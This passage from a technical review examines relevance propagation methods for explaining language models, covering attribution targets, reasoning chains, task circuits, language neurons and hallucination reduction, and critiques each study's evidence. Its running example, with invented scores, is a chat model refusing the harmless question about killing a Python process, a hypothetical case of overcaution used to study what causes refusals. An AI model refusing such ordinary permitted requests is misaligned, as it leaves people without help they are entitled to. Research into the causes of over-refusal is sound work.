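The edits confirm what these neurons do, but they are a weak test of whether relevance predicts the effect of an intervention. The candy edit combined two changes, so it doesn't show what switching off the cold neuron alone would have done. Strongly boosting any neuron whose output weights promote words for sweets might have had a similar effect, whatever its relevance to the original prompt. Achtibat and colleagues present the edits as examples and give no success rate over many prompts.

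Pruning uses the bottom of the relevance ranking, removing the parts of a model that seem to matter least. Jafari and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Hatefi and colleagues that uses LRP to prune language models, both to make them smaller and to isolate circuits. Predicting the effects of pruning is harder than finding a few important neurons because pruning removes many components at once. Small errors can add up, and two components that can replace each other may both look dispensable even though the model needs one of them.

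### What constant attention weights hide

Both Arora et al. and Yao et al. held attention weights constant when scoring neurons, as CP-LRP does. Ameisen et al. also hold them constant in attribution graphs, which they introduced in 2025. Their method replaces a model's MLP blocks with a substitute made of more readable features, then traces how the features influence one another on a single prompt. Because the attention weights and normalisation divisors are fixed at their values for that prompt, each feature's direct contribution to a later one is a simple product, and the contributions can be added together.

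As in the earlier example of the red and blue boxes, such an explanation leaves out what directed the attention. For instance, if the second "Tom" in the IOI prompt directs a head towards "Mary", it gets no credit for doing so. A neuron that affects the answer only by changing where a head attends scores exactly zero.

RelP's strong results on IOI don't show that this omission is harmless. Jafari and colleagues list a rule that holds attention weights constant, but in that test they let ordinary gradients pass through attention instead. The best evidence for holding the weights constant comes from subject-verb agreement, where the circuits found this way worked well in the unmodified model. This suggests the neurons in those circuits act mostly through the information that heads move, and much less by changing where heads attend.

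But agreement prompts also make the omission easy to miss. In "The key to the cabinet", the difficult part is making the verb agree with "key" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet". Yao and colleagues show how neurons at the subject represent its number and how a head carries that number to the verb, but their scores cannot show why the head attends to the subject. Patching between "key" and "keys" is unlikely to show it either, because the head should attend to the same position in both sentences. Testing this would require pairs of prompts in which the head attends to different positions.

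AttnLRP lets relevance pass through softmax, but this only partly solves the problem. In the saturated example, treating attention weights as constant predicts no change and AttnLRP's coefficient predicts a rise of 0.0009, but the true rise is 2. Recomputing the softmax, as Kramár and colleagues do, gives the right answer and takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all the queries and keys in a model. But it works only for patches to the queries and keys themselves. Researchers still have to patch a neuron several layers earlier and run the model again to find out whether that neuron changed where a head attended.

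## From one predicted token to a model's behaviour

LRP explains one number on one prompt, usually the logit of the next token, but people want to understand larger behaviours. A refusal, for example, is a whole reply, and the claim that a model refuses too readily covers many requests. To get from relevance scores to such a claim, researchers have to choose which number to explain and then combine the scores for many tokens and prompts, and each of these steps can change the conclusion.

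### The choice of target

Suppose a chat model refuses the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" Its reply starts with "Sorry", which had a logit of 9, compared with 8 for "To", which would have started a helpful answer. The table divides both logits among the words of the question, using invented scores.

| Words | Logit of "Sorry" | Logit of "To" | "Sorry" minus "To" |
|---|---|---|---|
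| How do I | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| kill | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| a Python process | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The last column needs no new rule. In the language-model versions of LRP, each layer divides relevance in the same proportions whichever logit the pass starts from, so the relevance scores for the difference between two logits equal one logit's scores minus the other's.

The words "How do I" contributed most to the "Sorry" logit, but they raised the "To" logit even more, so they counted against refusing. Only "kill" favoured "Sorry" over "To". A more basic problem with using a single logit is that something can receive relevance without affecting what the model writes. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so raising all of them equally doesn't change its output.

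But a difference depends on the chosen alternative. The model could also have refused with "I", as in "I can't help with that". Because both words open a refusal, "kill" might add 3 to the logit for "I" as well, and its score would then be zero when "Sorry" is compared with "I". Arras and colleagues had an easier choice in their agreement benchmark because they only had to compare the singular and plural forms of a verb.

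Explaining a token's log-probability takes every alternative into account at once, but the relevance scores shrink as the model becomes more confident in the token. If "Sorry" and "To" were the only options, their probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27, and the scores would be 0.27 times those in the last column. If the gap between the logits were 8 instead of 1, the factor would be about 0.0003. Adding up these scores over a long answer therefore gives almost no weight to tokens the model was sure of.

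### Long answers and chains of reasoning

A model makes 500 predictions to write a 500-token answer, and each prediction has its own relevance scores. The simplest way to explain the whole answer is to add up these scores. Walker and Ewetz call this row attribution in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* and object that it ignores how earlier parts of the answer influence later ones.

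Suppose the prompt is "Ana buys 3 boxes of 4 pens and loses 2", and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12, so she has 10." A backward pass from "10" treats the model's own "12" as an input, like a word in the prompt, and doesn't explain why the model wrote it. If "12" gets 70% of the positive score for "10" and the "2" in the prompt gets 30%, an explanation limited to the prompt's tokens credits only the "2".

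Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, passes the 70% back to whatever produced "12". If the "3" and the "4" in the prompt contributed equally to it, each receives 35%. With A for the table of direct shares between all tokens, and I for the identity matrix, the total influence is:

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The first term is direct influence, the second is influence through one intermediate token, and so on.

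They tested this on maths problems with irrelevant sentences added to the prompt, and measured how many of the sentences that mattered received roughly an equal share of the attribution. On Llama 3 8B, chaining raised this score from 0.26 to 0.44 for a method that removes sentences one at a time, but changed it little for integrated gradients, from 0.16 to 0.15. The comparison did not include LRP.

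Combining CAGE with LRP would lose LRP's negative scores, because CAGE sets them to zero. A word that made a refusal less likely would disappear from the explanation. Walker and Ewetz drop the negative scores because chaining them produces unstable totals. But chaining positive shares makes the scores for a late token a weighted average of the scores for earlier ones. Tokens with little direct influence from the prompt could therefore end up with similar explanations, much as repeated averaging made the z⁺-rule's heat-maps alike. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a newer method for reasoning models, produces both positive and negative scores.

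*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AttnLRP on whole responses from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reasons in text about an image before answering. It compares AttnLRP with FlashTrace, which follows influence back through a limited number of reasoning steps, and with the paper's own method, VTRACE, which adds up all paths with a series like the one above. The insertion test restores the highest-ranked input tokens first and measures how likely the original response becomes, so a higher score is better. The table covers five of the six benchmarks.

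| Benchmark | Image and text: AttnLRP | FlashTrace | VTRACE | Image only: AttnLRP | FlashTrace | VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.529 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.563 | 0.555 | 0.600 |
| MathVista | 0.512 | 0.574 | 0.647 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.662 |
| MMMU | 0.615 | 0.629 | 0.660 | 0.612 | 0.618 | 0.665 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.559 | 0.584 | 0.619 | 0.593 | 0.583 | 0.645 |
| MathVerse | 0.547 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.610 | 0.644 | 0.684 |

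AttnLRP trailed FlashTrace on all five benchmarks when the methods ranked image and text tokens together. When they ranked only image patches, AttnLRP led on two and nearly tied on two others. Its disadvantage therefore seems to come partly from how it weighs images against text, not only from a failure to trace the reasoning.

VTRACE relies heavily on chaining. Without chaining, its average score for image and text together fell from 0.610 to 0.470, below AttnLRP's average of about 0.55. This shows that chaining improves VTRACE's simple base score, but not how much it would add to AttnLRP. Chaining a full set of AttnLRP scores could also take a lot of memory, since AttnLRP already needed 87 GB at around 3,000 tokens, compared with 31 GB for VTRACE.

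The test also kept the response fixed, so when Yuan and colleagues removed part of the image, the model's context still included the reasoning it had originally written. Suppose the model wrote early on that a man wears a police cap, and later concluded that he is an officer. Hiding the cap makes the first statement less likely, but the conclusion can still follow from the earlier text. The test therefore measures how well the input supports a given response, not whether the model would have reached a different answer without the removed part.

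Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, argue for analysing reasoning by sentence rather than by token, because every generated token depends on all the previous ones. They found that a few sentences, usually those where the model plans or backtracks, have an outsized influence on the reasoning that follows. A plain sum over tokens gives those sentences no extra weight.

### Whether the same parts matter on every prompt

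Averaging relevance scores over prompts can hide important parts of a model. A neuron with a relevance of 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half has an average relevance of zero, although it matters every time. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani avoid this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by finding a separate circuit for each prompt and counting which parts recur.

They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI (choosing the right name), questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the model's parts with RelP and with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). RelP uses LRP's coefficients, while EAP-IG averages the ordinary slope over five points between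 the altered prompt and the original.

The top 10% of parts formed the circuit for that prompt, and parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the circuit for the task. Li and Subramani did this once for components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and once for individual MLP neurons. They then measured three things:

- **Reuse** is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
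- **Necessity** is the extra accuracy lost by switching off the task's circuit instead of a random set of the same size and type, divided by the original accuracy. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% with the random set and to 30% with the circuit, necessity is 0.5.
- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy lost by switching off the task's own circuit, minus the average loss from switching off the other five tasks' circuits.

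| | Components: EAP-IG | Components: RelP | Neurons: EAP-IG | Neurons: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits recur from prompt to prompt, but they are not very specific to the task. Switching off the circuit for addition, for instance, damages other tasks about as much as switching off their own circuits does. RelP's gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was above 13. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1.

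The neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific to their tasks, but fewer than 5% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit belong to the task's circuit. Neurons recurred far less than components at every circuit size the researchers tried, so the low overlap is not just due to the thousands of neurons with small scores in the top 10%. Features from sparse autoencoders, tested on one Gemma model, behaved much like neurons. The main results also held when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros.

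A circuit found for a whole task can leave out parts that matter on individual prompts, as happened with IOI. Switching off the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, as did switching off the 256 autoencoder features that IOI prompts shared. But switching off each prompt's own top 10% of features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. Scores can therefore be useful for individual prompts even when the parts those prompts share explain little.

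### How different circuits can pass the same test

EAP-IG and RelP often produced circuits with different components. Their component scores for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their component circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, meaning that 23% of the components in either circuit were in both. Two circuits of 20 components each would share seven or eight. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG circuits also contained more components from early layers than the RelP circuits, and in the Gemma models they consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks.

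Both methods' neuron circuits still did well on necessity. They could do so because a set of parts passes the necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random set. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of three parts, A, B and C, where each needs the one before. Removing any of them breaks the answer, so a method that identifies only A and a method that identifies only C would both pass. Both would fail a sufficiency test, which keeps the identified part and removes the rest.

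General-purpose parts of a model also pass necessity tests easily, because removing them can harm almost anything the model does. They can therefore be necessary for a task without explaining how the model does it. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text. Removing RelP's component circuits did barely more damage than removing random ones (a necessity of only 0.11).

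These tasks have short answers, and the study included no free-form writing or multi-step reasoning. It is still unknown whether circuits for refusal or invention would recur more or less often.

### Neurons labelled by language

Yifan Le and Yunliang Li used AttnLRP to look for neurons that serve one language in *CRANE*, published in January 2026. They ran LLaMA2-7B on English, Chinese and Vietnamese text and combined each neuron's relevance over the tokens of a sample. They then calculated the kurtosis of these values across samples, which is high when a few values are extreme:

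Kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here R is the neuron's relevance on a sample, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R. For example, CRANE labels a neuron "Vietnamese" if its kurtosis is high on Vietnamese text and low on text in the other languages.

This rule discards the size of the relevance. A neuron with a relevance of 0 on 99 samples and 0.01 on one has a kurtosis of about 98. A neuron whose relevance alternates between 4 and 6 matters on every sample but has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value.

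To test the labels, the researchers switched off each set of neurons and, as a control, the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows what share of its original accuracy the model lost on a test in each language.

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| "English" | 24% | 19% | 24% |
| Random, same number | 7% | 8% | 1% |
| "Chinese" | 5% | 4% | 10% |
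| Random, same number | 4% | 9% | 3% |
| "Vietnamese" | 23% | 19% | 40% |
| Random, same number | 2% | 6% | 3% |

Switching off the "English" and "Vietnamese" sets did much more damage than switching off random neurons, so the method found neurons that matter. The results support the language labels less well. Switching off the "English" neurons hurt performance in Vietnamese as much as in English, and switching off the "Chinese" neurons hurt performance in Chinese less than switching off random ones did. The paper states that CRANE was more selective than random masking in every setting, but on its own selectivity measure the "Chinese" set scored 0.078, below the random set's 0.153.

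Only the "Vietnamese" set looks selective here, and its neurons may matter more for reading comprehension than for Vietnamese. The Vietnamese test, Belebele, measures reading comprehension, while the English and Chinese tests are exams on many subjects. Belebele exists in 122 language variants, so using it for all three languages would have separated the effect of the language from the effect of the task.

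GPT-4o graded the models' free-form answers, and the results were mixed. In the original model, switching off the "Vietnamese" neurons lowered scores by 34% in English, 28% in Chinese and only 11% in Vietnamese. In the chat version, the same neurons looked selective for Vietnamese, since switching them off lowered scores by 1% in English, 19% in Chinese and 30% in Vietnamese.

None of this shows that LRP's scores were accurate. CRANE was compared with LAPE, which selects neurons by how often they activate, but the two methods differ in their selection rule as well as their scores. Applying CRANE's rule to gradient×input scores would have better tested whether LRP helped.

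### Using relevance to reduce hallucination

Itai Allouche and Joseph Keshet used relevance to change a model's behaviour directly in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, a study from May 2026. Models that answer questions about pictures sometimes describe objects that aren't there, possibly because they rely too much on the text. The researchers' method, LIME, tries to correct this each time the model writes a token:

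1. It uses AttnLRP to divide the token's logit among the image and text inputs.
2. It adjusts the keys and values in the attention layers to move relevance from text to image, with a penalty for changing the next-token probabilities too much.
3. After a few such adjustments, the model writes its token and LIME discards the changes.

On questions about whether an object is in a picture, LIME raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9%. When the model described pictures, the share of sentences that mentioned an object that wasn't there fell from 52% to 42.7%. The descriptions mentioned slightly fewer of the real objects (72% instead of 75.2%), so some of that improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall. In two other models, both measures improved.

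The study includes useful controls, which keep the procedure the same but change which inputs gain or lose relevance:

| Change in relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.24% |
| Raise it for random tokens | 83.35% |
| Raise it for the whole image (LIME) | 90.44% |
| Lower it for the whole image | 82.65% |
| Raise it for the object in question | 92.12% |
| Lower it for the object in question | 79.82% |

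Adjusting the model at random did almost nothing, so the improvement depends on directing relevance toward the image. But these controls used only questions about objects that were present, so the correct answer was always "yes" and the only possible hallucination was to answer "no" about a real object. A change that made the model answer "yes" more often would also have scored well. The full benchmark includes absent objects and LIME improved results there too, so a bias toward "yes" can't easily explain the whole gain. The controls still don't show why the model reported fewer objects that weren't there.

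Allouche and Keshet also compared relevance before and after the adjustment on 100 questions. The image's share of relevance rose by 12.1 percentage points for the 23 answers that LIME corrected, but by only 3.1 points for the 11 that stayed wrong. However, they measured relevance for whichever answer the model gave. When LIME corrected an answer, the word being explained changed from "no" to "yes", which may account for some of the larger rise.

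The best evidence that the scores track something real is that relevance shifted toward the object. LIME raises relevance for the whole image without using the object's location, yet the share of the image's relevance inside the box around the object rose from 27% to 35%. This supports the scores to some extent, because people drew the boxes independently of LRP. But inaccurate scores could still push the model to use the image more, and the controls did not replace LRP with attention weights or gradients. The study therefore gives good evidence that the intervention helped, but much less evidence that the attributions were correct.

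### Which claims about behaviour the evidence supports

For the refused question about Python, a relevance map for "Sorry" minus "To" would make "kill" a candidate cause of the refusal. Replacing "kill" with "stop" and rerunning the model would test whether it is one. If the model then answered, the wording would be a confirmed cause of that refusal, even if the rest of the map were wrong.

A claim about refusals in general concerns an average effect, so testing it requires new prompts and a matched control. Suppose switching off a set of neurons cuts refusals from 60% to 20%, while switching off random neurons cuts them only to 55%. The chosen neurons then matter for refusal on average, but they may not have caused a given refusal, as the IOI results show. Researchers would also need to check the model's performance on other tasks, since a model that can no longer write properly will also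 refuse less often.

A *mechanism* is a stronger claim because it requires an account of what each part does and how the parts together produce the behaviour. The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b comes closest, but it is still unclear why the attention head finds the subject. Agreement there involves a choice between two verb forms, whereas a refusal can take many forms, and different prompts may trigger it in different ways. Li and Subramani raise the possibility of redefining a circuit as a fuzzy set of parts that varies with the input. If refusal works like that, a single list of neurons would not be enough, and an account of the mechanism would have to specify which parts produce refusal on which prompts.
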